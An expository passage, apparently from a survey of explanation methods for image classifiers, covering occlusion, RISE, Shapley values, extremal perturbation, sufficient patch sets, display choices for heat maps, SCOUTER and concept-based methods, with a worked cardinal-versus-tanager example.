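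Some versions rescale the result. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) records the relative fall in the probability, adds it to every pixel under the mask, and divides the map by its total. After that division, the map's values no longer show how far the probability fell.

### Averaging over random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many regions at once, in random combinations. If f is the probability of the chosen category, I the picture and M a random mask that keeps some pixels and blackens the rest, the value of pixel λ is

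S(λ) = E[f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1]

This is the average probability over all masks that keep the pixel. With N sampled masks, the estimate is

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M(λ)])) Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

Each mask starts as a 7 by 7 grid whose cells are kept or hidden with equal probability. The procedure smoothly enlarges the grid to the size of the picture and shifts it by a random amount. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per picture for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, and still found some maps noisy. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that interpreting a pixel's score as an average over the masks that include it ignores the enlargement, which leaves some pixels dimmed rather than fully kept or hidden.

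In one example from the RISE paper, ResNet50 identified a cow in a photograph of sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep. The model may have mistaken it for a cow because the training pictures contained few black sheep.

A location's RISE value includes the effects of other visible locations, so it is not the location's share of the score, although it is easy to misread that way. In the bird example, suppose a mask keeps each of the four locations with probability ½, and the score is the Cardinal logit. The average logit when the head is kept is 2 + ½(1 + 1.5 + 0) = 3.25. For the wing, body and background, it is 2.75, 3 and 2.25. The background gets 2.25 although it contributes nothing, because each of the other locations is visible half the time. To isolate a location's effect, one has to subtract the average logit over the masks that hide it. The differences are 2,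 1, 1.5 and 0, the same as the contributions in the original table.

### Shapley values over regions

Shapley values average over combinations in a way that guarantees completeness, with the fully hidden picture as the reference. Let N be the set of all n regions, and let v(S) be the score when only the regions in S keep their content. The value of region i is

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

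The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the regions in S come before region i. The second is the change in the score when region i is added to the regions in S. The sum is therefore the average change in the score from adding region i, over all orderings.

An exact calculation needs the score of every combination of regions. Four regions have 16 combinations, but a 7 by 7 grid has about 560 trillion, so in practice people sample combinations. RISE's kept-minus-hidden difference gives every combination of the other regions equal weight if each region is kept half the time. Shapley values instead give each size of combination the same total weight, which makes them add up to the difference in score between the full image and the image with every region hidden.

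In the bird example, revealing a given location always has the same effect, so the Shapley values are again 2, 1, 1.5 and 0. When regions interact, a region's average effect may not equal its effect in any particular situation.

### Necessity, sufficiency and combination

Removing a region tests whether it is necessary for a score, and showing only that region tests whether it is sufficient. In the bird example, the head is both necessary and sufficient for the choice between Cardinal and Summer Tanager. Removing it leaves the two logits tied, and showing only the head gives logits of 2 and −0.25, the same gap of 2.25 as in the whole picture. But the result depends on which score is measured, because the head alone gives a Cardinal logit of only 2, compared with 4.5 for the whole picture.

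The two tests can also disagree completely. Suppose a score depends on two regions, a and b, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. Both are present in the picture, and the reference is (0, 0). The table compares three ways the regions could combine.

| Rule | Score with both | Cost of removing one | Score with only one | Shapley values | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices: min(1, a + b) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
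| Both needed: max(0, a + b − 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Separate contributions: (a + b) / 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The Shapley values agree because, with two regions, each one is the average of the two tests:

φₐ = ½[v({a}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({a, b}) − v({b})]

This is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 when either region suffices and ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 when both are needed, so each region gets 0.5 in both cases. Integrated Gradients gives the same result for a similar reason. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient for each region is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second if either suffices, and the reverse if both are needed. Both methods compute the shares correctly, but a map of 0.5 and 0.5 doesn't show whether hiding one region would leave the score unchanged, halve it or reduce it to 0.

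The raw RISE value for each region is 1 if either region suffices, 0.5 if both are needed and 0.75 if their contributions are separate. The usual rescaling for display makes all three maps identical.

In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) argue that occlusion may underestimate the importance of both regions in the "either suffices" case, because it gives each of them zero. Like the zero gradient of a saturated score, this zero is wrong as a measure of a region's share of the score, but it is the correct effect of removing that region alone.

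Computing v({a, b}) − v({a}) − v({b}) + v(∅) for each pair of regions a and b would distinguish these cases. The result is −1 if either region suffices, 1 if both are needed and 0 if their contributions are separate. A 7 by 7 grid has 1,176 pairs, which is few enough to test but far too many to show in one heat map. The pairwise values also leave out combinations of three or more regions.

### Searching for the smallest sufficient region

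Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, search directly for a region that sustains the score. An earlier method by Fong and Vedaldi maximised the score minus penalties for the mask's size and roughness, but the result depended on how heavily each penalty counted, with no clear way to choose. The newer method fixes the area instead. Among smooth masks m that keep a fraction a of the picture x and blur the rest, it looks for the one with the highest score Φ:

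mₐ = argmax Φ(m ⊗ x), over smooth masks of area a

It then reports the smallest area whose best mask reaches a chosen score Φ₀:

a* = min{a : Φ(mₐ ⊗ x) ≥ Φ₀}

In most of the experiments, Φ is the logit of the true category and Φ₀ is its value for the whole picture. To hold the area fixed, the method sorts the mask's values and penalises any difference from a list with the right number of zeros and ones.

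In principle, no smooth region smaller than the final mask would sustain the score, but Fong and colleagues try only six areas, from 5% to 80%, and a gradient search can miss the best mask. A result of 20% therefore means that the search found a mask that sustained the score at 20% but not at 10%. In a photograph of a porcupine, the best 15% scored higher than the whole picture, so some of the rest must have lowered the score.

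The method can also search for the region whose removal lowers the score most. Comparing the two searches shows whether either of two regions suffices or both are needed. If either suffices, the smallest region that sustains the score is one of them, but both must be removed to destroy it. If both are needed, the smallest region that sustains the score includes both, but removing either one destroys it. A third version maximises the score of the kept part minus the score of the hidden part. It selects both regions in either case, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

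*What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) trains a second network to produce masks with a similar double aim. The classifier should assign the correct labels to the kept part and nearly equal probabilities to all categories for the hidden part. Further terms keep the masks small and smooth. Once trained, the network produces a mask for every category in one pass, which is much faster than searching for a new mask for each picture. But each mask is a prediction that the region is sufficient and that nothing useful remains outside it, and checking this takes two more runs of the classifier.

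### How much is "sufficient"?

Researchers set very different standards for sufficiency. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) call a set of pixels sufficient if masking all other pixels leaves the top label unchanged and no smaller part of the set has this property. They call a set necessary if it is a minimal set whose masking changes the label, and complete if it is both sufficient and necessary. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses the same kind of definition of sufficiency for medical images.

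In one example, ResNet50 labels a picture "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of pixels is sufficient for the label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. A complete set has a confidence of 0.757, higher than the whole picture, and hiding it changes the label to "toilet seat". A complete set that also reproduces the original confidence had to include 82% of the picture. A statement that "these pixels suffice" could refer to any of these sets.

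Pixels that are sufficient for a label when everything else is masked can also stop being sufficient when more of the image is revealed. Kelly and Chockler found pixels sufficient for "ladybug" in one photograph, but revealing at most 20 more changed the label to "eft", a young newt. The model labels the whole photograph "ladybug".

Fong and colleagues report that evidence accumulates steadily in 98.45% of ImageNet validation pictures, but this doesn't rule out cases like the ladybug, where a badly chosen addition changes the label. They compare only the best mask at each area, and only areas below a*. With their six standard areas, a picture whose a* is 5% or 10% automatically counts as steady, because it has at most one smaller area to consider.

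### Several sufficient regions in one picture

Real networks can often recognise an object from any of several parts of an image. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a review by a group at Oregon State University, describes a network that could recognise a school bus from one small patch. Removing that patch did not reduce the network's confidence, because other parts of the picture were enough.

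Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, searched for such alternatives systematically. They divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and looked for minimal sets of patches that gave VGG at least 90% of its original confidence when all other patches were set to zero. Testing every combination was impossible, so they used beam search, which starts from several promising patches, adds one patch at a time to each candidate set, and keeps only the highest-scoring sets at each step.

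In 80% of the pictures, the search found a sufficient set of at most ten patches, about 20% of the area. Choosing patches from a Grad-CAM map did so in only about half. The usual Grad-CAM map is therefore not a reliable guide to the smallest region that is sufficient for the classifier.

Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 sufficient sets of patches per picture if the sets may not overlap, and 4.51 if two sets may share one patch. These averages are hard to reconcile with their breakdown. Without overlap, 79% of pictures have just one set and 18% have two to five. With one shared patch allowed, 59% have just one and 31% have two to five. The Oregon State review also gives a figure of about 30%. Alternative sets are therefore common, though the averages probably exaggerate how common. However, a search that keeps a limited number of candidates can miss some sets.

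Shitole and colleagues draw a structured attention graph to show how the patches in a set combine. Each sufficient set is at the top of a branch, and each step down removes one patch and gives the new confidence. In one case, VGG misclassified a seashore as a shopping cart because of a fence. The fence alone gave 52% confidence, and the fence with its reflection gave more than 83%. The reflection alone was not enough. A heat map could have marked both regions, but not shown that the reflection worked mainly as a supplement to the fence.

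*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) also looks for several sufficient sets per picture at the 90% threshold. It uses irregular segments instead of square patches and blurs the rest of the picture.

### Do transformers combine regions differently?

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, applied this kind of search to 5,000 ImageNet images and a range of networks, replacing removed patches with blur. They then removed patches from each sufficient set one at a time and counted the reduced sets that still gave at least half of the original confidence. The count is zero if every patch in the set is needed, and large if the patches' contributions are closer to additive.

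They call this additive behaviour compositional, although the term could wrongly suggest that all the parts are needed. They call a network disjunctive if it reaches high confidence from any of several small sets of parts.

| Network | Sufficient sets per picture | Patches per set | Reduced sets with at least half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, older training | 6.76 | 7.28 | 297 |
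| ResNet50, newer training | 11.01 | 5.94 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 8.95 | 7.72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.22 | 5.77 | 468 |

Swin-T and DeiT-S are transformers. The distilled DeiT-S was also trained on the outputs of a convolutional network, and its results resemble those of the newer ResNet50. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network with design features taken from transformers.

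Jiang and colleagues conclude that ordinary transformers are more compositional and conventional convolutional networks more disjunctive. The last column supports the claim about transformers. The claim about convolutional networks fits the newer ResNet50 but not the older one, which has fewer alternative sets than either ordinary transformer in the table.

Larger sets have more possible subsets, which could inflate the last column for Swin-T. But set size can't explain the result for ConvNeXt-T, whose sets are smaller than those of the older ResNet50 yet yield 18 times as many reduced sets.

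The choice between attention and convolution mattered less than normalisation, the step that keeps activations within a stable range. Jiang and colleagues trained two versions of ConvNeXt that differed only in this step. Both had 9.31 sufficient sets per picture, with about 6.5 patches per set. However, 3,090 reduced sets passed the test with layer normalisation, which works across channels, compared with only 673 with batch normalisation, which treats each channel separately. A similar change to Swin reduced the count from 4,276 to 943. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few large activations dominate the prediction.

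This is strong evidence that networks of similar accuracy can combine regions in different ways. But Jiang and colleagues say that any of the networks may use any of these strategies on a given image, so finding out how a network treated a particular image requires testing it on that image.

### What stands for "absent"

All these experiments replace a region with something, and no replacement is neutral. Setting the pixels to zero produces black if it is done before the software subtracts the average colour of the training pictures, and that average colour if it is done after. Filling a region with black has the same drawback as using a black reference image, since covering a cardinal's black mask with black would change almost nothing.

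A constant patch also has edges and a shape. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022) notes that a grey square on the background of a handwritten digit may look like a 0, or like part of an 8 or 9. Petsiuk and colleagues similarly note that an oval piece of a picture, revealed on a plain canvas, might be classified as a balloon. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes occlusion with random pixel values, which avoids a uniform patch but adds a texture.

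Blur creates fewer sharp edges, but it may remove too little. Petsiuk and colleagues found that a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings and the remaining coarse detail. The Oregon State group therefore checks that the classifier's confidence on a completely blurred image is close to zero before using that image to fill removed regions.

The choice of replacement can change the results a great deal. When Jiang and colleagues replaced blur with grey, the number of reduced sets fell from 7,268 to 1,374 for Swin-T and from 5,360 to 769 for ConvNeXt-T, but only from 297 to 234 for the older ResNet50. Swin-T had about 24 times as many sets as ResNet50 under blur and about 6 times as many under grey. Its sets were larger than ResNet50's under blur (8.01 patches against 7.28) but smaller under grey (6.99 against 7.65). Jiang and colleagues attribute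 the lower counts to the disruptive effect of grey patches. Some of the difference may also come from colours and coarse shapes that the blurred patches retain.

A generated filling can look more natural. But a generator given the rest of a cardinal may paint the bird's black face mask back in, and the removal effect will then be close to zero. The result measures only what the region adds to what can already be inferred from its surroundings. Shrikumar and colleagues mention a related method by Zintgraf and colleagues (2017), which averages the prediction over possible contents of the patch instead of choosing one.

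The choice of filling sometimes matters less when the score is contrastive. In the bird example, removing the head lowers the Cardinal logit by 2 if the filling is zeros and by 0.5 if it is plain red plumage. The gap between the two logits falls by 2.25 in both cases, because red cancels in the difference and neither filling contains a facial mask.

### Pictures unlike any in training

Even a carefully chosen filling produces pictures that the classifier never saw in training. According to the Oregon State review, a network is only guaranteed to work on data similar to its training data, and tiny changes can otherwise have unpredictable effects. The score may therefore fall because the picture is strange rather than because evidence was removed. Searching for the mask with the largest effect makes this problem worse, because the search may find a pattern that disrupts the network without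 covering the evidence it normally uses.

Coarse, smooth masks reduce this risk, which is one reason for RISE's small grids and for the smoothness limit in extremal perturbation. Testing sufficiency as well as necessity also helps. A mask that merely disrupts the network can lower the score, but the part it hides will usually not sustain the score alone. iGOS++ identifies this weakness in I-GOS, an earlier method from the same Oregon State group, and adds the sufficiency requirement.

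iGOS++ maps for a network that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays sometimes highlighted printed characters instead of the lungs. The researchers confirmed that the network could diagnose some patients from the characters alone, with the chest blurred. The blurred images were unusual inputs, but random disruption is unlikely to produce a confident diagnosis. Removing the characters from the data also made the classifiers work better on new cases.

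Testing several fillings also helps. Kelly and Chockler define a stricter kind of sufficient set, which must preserve the label under every filling in a chosen collection. They see no natural equivalent for necessary sets, but one can still report how much a removal effect varies across fillings, which is more informative than a single value.

Even with these precautions, removal harms some networks more than others. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment that removed a random half of each ImageNet picture. DeiT-S still reached 70% accuracy, while ResNet50 fell to 0.1%. Most of the altered pictures must still have contained enough evidence for DeiT-S to classify them, so ResNet50's drop probably had much to do with how that evidence was presented.

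This complicates using removal to compare architectures. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compares explanation methods across networks and uses RISE as a control because it needs no gradients or internal activations, so it works the same way on every network. But if missing patches affect one network more than another, the same masks can produce different maps even when both networks rely on the same regions of the original picture.

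## Showing direction, extent and visual content

Every method so far produces an array of numbers, but people usually see a coloured picture. Software commonly removes the negative numbers, rescales the rest and sometimes applies a threshold before drawing the picture. Each of these steps changes what a reader can conclude about the classifier.

### What the display leaves out

In the bird example, the Summer Tanager map has a value of −0.25 at the head because the mask lowers the Summer Tanager logit by more than the red raises it. The table shows how three common display steps change this map. The last column shows the values after subtracting the map's smallest value from the value at every location and then dividing by the largest result.

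| Location | Original value | ReLU | Absolute value | Rescaled to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Body | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |

ReLU sets the head to 0, the same value as the background, so the map no longer distinguishes evidence against the tanager from no evidence. Taking absolute values makes the head look like weak support for the tanager. Rescaling to 0–1 keeps the order of the locations but moves the zero, so the background appears to support the tanager slightly. Dividing every value by the largest absolute value, 1.5, avoids these problems because the head gets −0.17 and the background stays at 0.

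Any such rescaling still discards the map's overall magnitude, which can be informative. Selvaraju and colleagues ran a localisation test in which they could also reject a category as absent if the largest value in its Grad-CAM map fell below a threshold. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, against 60.30% for an earlier method. If software rescales each map to its own maximum, a map for a category that isn't in the picture can look as bright as one for a category that is.

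Thresholding a map removes the differences among the values above the threshold. To draw a box around an object, Selvaraju and colleagues keep every location above 15% of the map's maximum and box the largest connected piece. On the Cardinal map, this would treat the wing's contribution of 1 and the head's contribution of 2 as equal. A threshold at 60% of the maximum would remove the wing, which accounts for 22% of the logit.

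Selvaraju and colleagues use a ReLU in Grad-CAM to keep only features that support the category, because they expect locations with negative values to belong to other categories in the picture. In their tests on ImageNet, removing the ReLU raised the error in locating objects from 59.65% to 74.98%. But using the absolute values of the gradients lowered the error slightly, to 58.19%, even though this erases the difference between channels that raise the score and channels that lower it. Most ImageNet pictures contain only one category, as Selvaraju and colleagues point out, so a method can find the object without getting the direction right.

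*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) goes further and uses only positive gradients to weight the channels. A version that also used negative gradients did worse than ordinary Grad-CAM. This supports using only positive gradients for the tasks tested, but it doesn't imply that negative values carry no information about the classifier.

ReLU sometimes leaves nothing to display. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* found Grad-CAM maps that were zero everywhere and excluded them as uninformative. Such a map may have been negative everywhere before the ReLU, which would mean something different from a map of zeros.

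### Reading a negative Grad-CAM map

The simplest way to show negative evidence is to reverse the sign before applying ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues do this by negating the gradients in Grad-CAM, and call the result a counterfactual explanation. Removing the regions it highlights should raise the network's confidence in the category. For the tanager, the reversed map is 0.25 at the head and 0 elsewhere, and erasing the head raises the tanager's probability from 0.10 to 0.50. Most of that rise comes from a drop of 2 in the Cardinal logit, since the tanager's own logit rises by only 0.25.

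Li and colleagues doubt that such maps show evidence against a category. They argue that gradients replace the classifier with a linear approximation around the current picture, so the map may miss the regions that match negative patterns. The objection is fair for networks with several layers after the feature tensor. But in a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, the logit is linear in the last feature tensor, so the approximation is exact.

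Even there, the reversed map shows only places where the evidence against the category outweighs the evidence for it. If the cardinal's head had a red activation of 4 instead of 2, it would contribute (4 − 3) / 4 = 0.25 to the Summer Tanager logit. The reversed map would then be blank, although the mask would still lower the logit by 0.75.

### SCOUTER: a score made from attention

Li and colleagues built SCOUTER so that the map would be part of the classification, with separate versions for positive and negative evidence. They start from a linear classifier, which computes a category's score as w·v + b from a feature vector v, and treat w as a weighted sum of patterns:

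w = Σᵢ γᵢsᵢ

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Explainable Image Recognition via Enhanced Slot-attention Based Classifier* that if the patterns are chosen so that each product sᵢ·v is zero or more, a pattern with a positive γᵢ supports the category and one with a negative γᵢ counts against it.

The same weights can be split into patterns in more than one way. For example, the Summer Tanager logit has weights of 1 for red and −1 for mask. These could be split into a positive pattern, "red", and a negative pattern, "mask", or into twice the pattern "red" minus a pattern that responds equally to red and mask. In the second case, even the plain red body matches a negative pattern, although its total contribution is still 1.5. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of patterns is rather arbitrary, and want training to favour patterns of a useful size.

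SCOUTER replaces the usual last layer with a form of slot attention, a mechanism other researchers designed to pick out objects. An ordinary convolutional network produces a feature tensor. A further layer reduces it to 64 channels and applies ReLU, so no activation is negative. Each category has its own slot, a learned vector that the network compares with the features and position of every location. A sigmoid function turns each comparison into an attention weight between 0 and 1. The network updates the slot with the weighted features and runs this cycle three times.

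The score for category l is then

o_l = e · Σⱼ A_l(j) f(j)

where A_l(j) is the category's final attention weight at location j, and f(j) is the sum of the 64 activations there. The sum f(j) is the same for every category, so the categories differ only in their attention weights. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. SCOUTER displays the weights A_l(j), enlarged to the size of the picture.

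The constant e sets whether a category's map shows evidence for or against that category. With e = +1, a category gets a high score only if its attention weights are high, so its map shows support. With e = −1, no score can be above zero, and the model predicts the category with the least evidence against it. For example, scores of −0.2 for Cardinal and −3 for Summer Tanager would give Cardinal a probability of about 0.94. The tanager's map would be brighter because it would show more evidence that the bird is not a tanager.

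To control the size of the regions, Li and colleagues add an area loss to the usual classification loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ Σ_l Σⱼ A_l(j)

A larger λ penalises attention more heavily. In a photograph of a hen, the negative version with a small λ used the neck feathers as evidence against "cock", while a larger λ moved the highlight to the wattle. Changing λ therefore affects which evidence the classifier learns to use, as well as how much of it the picture shows.

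However, the area loss doesn't directly limit the size of contributions. If training halved every attention weight and doubled every activation in f, the scores would stay the same but the area loss would halve. A smaller area loss can therefore mean a dimmer map rather than a smaller region.

### What the SCOUTER tests measured

The main comparison uses the first 100 ImageNet categories. Area is the total of the map's values, apparently averaged per pixel, and precision is the fraction of that total inside a box around the object. SS-CAM is a smoothed, gradient-free relative of Grad-CAM. SCOUTER+ is the positive version of SCOUTER.

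| Map | Area | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.084 | 0.776 |
| Extremal perturbation | 0.146 | 0.894 |
| SS-CAM | 0.106 | 0.790 |
| SS-CAM, values below 0.2 removed | 0.050 | 0.824 |
| SCOUTER+, λ = 1 | 0.156 | 0.849 |
| SCOUTER+, λ = 10 | 0.048 | 0.926 |

Dimming a whole map does not change its precision, so the rise from 0.849 to 0.926 shows that the larger λ concentrated attention on the object. But precision does not measure whether the classifier relied on the highlighted part of the object. Grad-CAM and SCOUTER also explain different networks here, because the Grad-CAM maps come from an ordinary classifier.

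Li and colleagues included thresholded SS-CAM maps to test whether they could get small regions without a new classifier. The threshold reduced the area to SCOUTER's level, but the maps did much worse on two tests that add or remove pixels in rank order. The insertion score fell from 0.714 to 0.601 (higher is better), and the deletion score rose from 0.457 to 0.778 (lower is better). Since a threshold doesn't change the order of the pixels it keeps, the scores must have worsened because the order of the faint pixels was lost. This is good evidence that the faint parts of a map can matter, though it covers only one method and one threshold.

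Another table compares the areas of maps for categories that are more or less similar to the true category, with similarity measured by their positions in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.

| Category explained | SCOUTER+ | SCOUTER− |
|---|---|---|
| True category | 0.0476 | 0.0097 |
| Highly similar | 0.0259 | 0.0141 |
| Similar | 0.0093 | 0.0185 |
| Dissimilar | 0.0039 | 0.0204 |

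The table's clear trends follow almost automatically from the design, so they mostly confirm that the classifier gives sensible scores. All categories share the same f(j), so a category with a higher score in the positive version generally requires more attention, and similar categories tend to get higher scores. In the negative version, the categories with the most attention get the lowest scores.

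In the medical case study, SCOUTER classified photographs of eyes as healthy or as having glaucoma. The positive version classified all the test pictures correctly and the negative version 99.5%, compared with 98.6% for an ordinary classifier. In the example shown, the maps highlighted blood vessels in the optic disc that the disease had deformed, and doctors confirmed that this made clinical sense. Li and colleagues argue that doctors also need reasons to rule a disease out.

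SCOUTER's training became unstable with more than 100 categories. Li and colleagues suspected that it was getting harder to find patterns that appear in every picture of one category but not in others. Wang and colleagues fixed the problem in a successor, E-SCOUTER, by dividing each category's attention weights by their sum plus one. They think very large attention values caused the instability. Since this simple change fixed it, a shortage of distinctive patterns was probably not the main cause.

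E-SCOUTER trains reliably on all 1,000 ImageNet categories. With a ResNet-50 network, its positive version classifies 76.0% of pictures correctly and its negative version 75.2%, compared with 75.5% for an ordinary classifier. On the 200 bird species of CUB-200, both versions are less accurate than an ordinary classifier, at 77.3% and 75.4% against 78.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the species and the small number of pictures of each.

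On chest X-rays, only 25% of the positive map's total fell inside the areas doctors had marked as diseased, though this was higher than the 19% for Grad-CAM++ on an ordinary classifier.

### How much of "how" SCOUTER answers

SCOUTER makes direction explicit, since every contribution has the sign of e. But its positive and negative versions are separately trained networks, as are E-SCOUTER's. If the positive version diagnoses glaucoma, the negative version's map shows what would count against "normal" in a separate network that played no part in the diagnosis.

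Li and colleagues note that the reasons for accepting "glaucoma" need not match the reasons for rejecting "normal". Within one softmax classifier with two categories, though, anything that widens the gap between the scores favours one category and counts against the other to the same extent. The maps can disagree because they describe two classifiers. A single positive SCOUTER could provide a signed, contrastive map, because the gap between two of its scores is

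o_A − o_B = Σⱼ [A_A(j) − A_B(j)] f(j)

Each term is positive where the location favours A and negative where it favours B.

Another problem with the displayed maps is that they show attention weights, not contributions. Suppose a category has an attention weight of 0.9 at a location where the activations add up to 1, and 0.3 where they add up to 6. The contributions are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, so the first location looks three times as bright but contributes half as much. Wang and colleagues rightly say that regions with a larger weighted value influence the prediction more, but their conclusion that the attention map shows these regions directly would hold only if f were the same everywhere.

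Multiplying the two numbers before drawing the map would fix this, because the resulting shares would add up exactly to the score. The original display is still a fair way to compare two categories at one location, where f is the same for both. In E-SCOUTER, that comparison also requires the normalised weights. For each category these weights add up to less than 1, so their average on a 7 by 7 grid cannot exceed about 0.02. The reported averages go up to 0.29, so they must describe the weights before normalisation or after some rescaling.

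Even the corrected map would not give the effect of removing a region. The slots gather features from the whole picture as they update, so hiding the wing could change the attention at the head. The map also doesn't identify the visual content that mattered. In Wang and colleagues' example of a handwritten 1, the negative version highlights the vertical stroke as evidence against "7". This gives the location and direction of the evidence but not the reason for it, which they suggest may be the angle of the line or the lack of a horizontal one.

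### "Where" without "what"

This gap underlies a common objection to attribution maps in general. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that knowing which part of an image a network uses does not explain how the network uses it. One example shows two maps of the same image, one for a dog breed and one for a musical instrument, and neither map explains its label. Rudin also warns that such maps can create false confidence in both the explanation and the classifier, and recommends interpretable models instead.

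In the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) reaches a similar view from user tests, where attribution maps helped people find simple biases but not understand more complex behaviour. The thesis considers two possible reasons. One is that the maps show which image regions a model uses but not what it detects in them. The other is that the models' reasoning differs too much from people's, in which case a more detailed explanation might not help much either.

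The objection is right about ordinary maps, but the missing information is not always hard to recover. In the bird example, the map hides how much of the head's contribution came from red and how much from the mask only because it adds the channels together. Keeping the channels apart gives two maps for each category:

| Location | Cardinal: red | Cardinal: mask | Tanager: red | Tanager: mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
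| Head | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| Wing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Body | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The positive and negative evidence at the head is now visible for the tanager, where the single map showed only −0.25.

### Splitting the map by channel

Concept relevance propagation, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, does the same for a deep network. It follows layer-wise relevance propagation but, at a chosen layer, keeps the relevance of one channel and sets the rest to zero:

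Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · δⱼ · Rⱼ

As before, Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, and the fraction is input i's share of what the neuron receives. The only addition is the filter δⱼ, which is 1 for neurons in the chosen channel and 0 for all others. The method then passes the remaining relevance down to the pixels, producing a map for that channel alone. Below the chosen layer, the method divides relevance in fixed proportions, so the maps of all the layer's channels add up to the ordinary map.

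A channel has only a number, such as 187, so the next step is to find out what it responds to. The usual approach is to collect the pictures that activate it most strongly. Achtibat and colleagues instead collect the pictures in which it is most relevant to a category, because a channel can be very active without affecting the prediction. Their method then computes the channel's map for each picture, crops the picture to the relevant part and masks the rest (*Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, 2022). A person then looks at the crops and names the channel.

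For the northern flicker with the red head stripe, the split maps show that the dotted texture of the plumage was the most relevant feature. The example crops for one channel at the head were all red, which suggests that the stripe's colour mattered. This channel also responded to some red in the tail.

The method can show evidence for and against a category within one decision. Achtibat and colleagues found several channels that responded to buttons or keys, often in the same parts of a picture. When the network classified a photograph of a remote control as "remote control", the channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the channel for laptop keys had negative relevance. For the category "laptop" in a photograph of a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. An ordinary map would add these channels together. SCOUTER can show both directions, but it needs two networks to do so.

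The names are much less certain than the numbers. Achtibat and colleagues say that names such as "red spot" and "black eyes" come from their "subjective understanding" of the examples. When they chose examples by activation, one channel seemed to detect white strokes. Examples chosen by relevance for the category "safe" showed that the network used the channel there to detect watermarks. The channel also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so no single name covers all its uses.

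A channel's relevance also does not measure how much the prediction would change if the channel were removed. Achtibat and colleagues switched off the channels most relevant to the watermark one after another and found that these channels helped the prediction but were not decisive, because the network had other evidence for the safe.

### Concepts spread over several channels

A visual feature may also be spread over several channels. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, therefore look for combinations of channels. They cut pictures that the network assigns to one category into crops and record each crop's average activations in a matrix A, with one row per crop. They then approximate it as the product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries:

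A ≈ UWᵀ

Each column of W defines a concept as a mixture of channels, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one crop. People interpret a concept by looking at the crops that contain the most of it. If those crops seem to mix several things, they can take the top 10% of crops and repeat the procedure at an earlier layer.

The bird example can be factorised in more than one way. One solution has the concepts "red" and "mask", with the head containing 2 of the first and 3 of the second. Another has the concepts "red" and "masked red face", a mixture of 2 parts red and 3 parts mask, so the head contains one masked red face and no separate red. Both solutions reproduce every location exactly without negative numbers, but 0.5 of the head's contribution is attributed to red plumage in the first and none in the second. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the factorisation is generally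 not unique.

To measure a concept's importance, they multiply the amounts of all the concepts by random numbers between 0 and 1 and run the rest of the network. The total Sobol index of concept i is the fraction of the output's variance that involves that concept, alone or in combination with others:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | M₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

Here Y is the output and M₋ᵢ stands for the random numbers of all the other concepts. The index captures interactions between concepts but not whether a concept raises or lowers the output. In the bird example, with "red" and "mask" as the concepts, the indices for the Summer Tanager logit are 0.94 for red and 0.06 for mask, which doesn't show that the mask lowers the logit.

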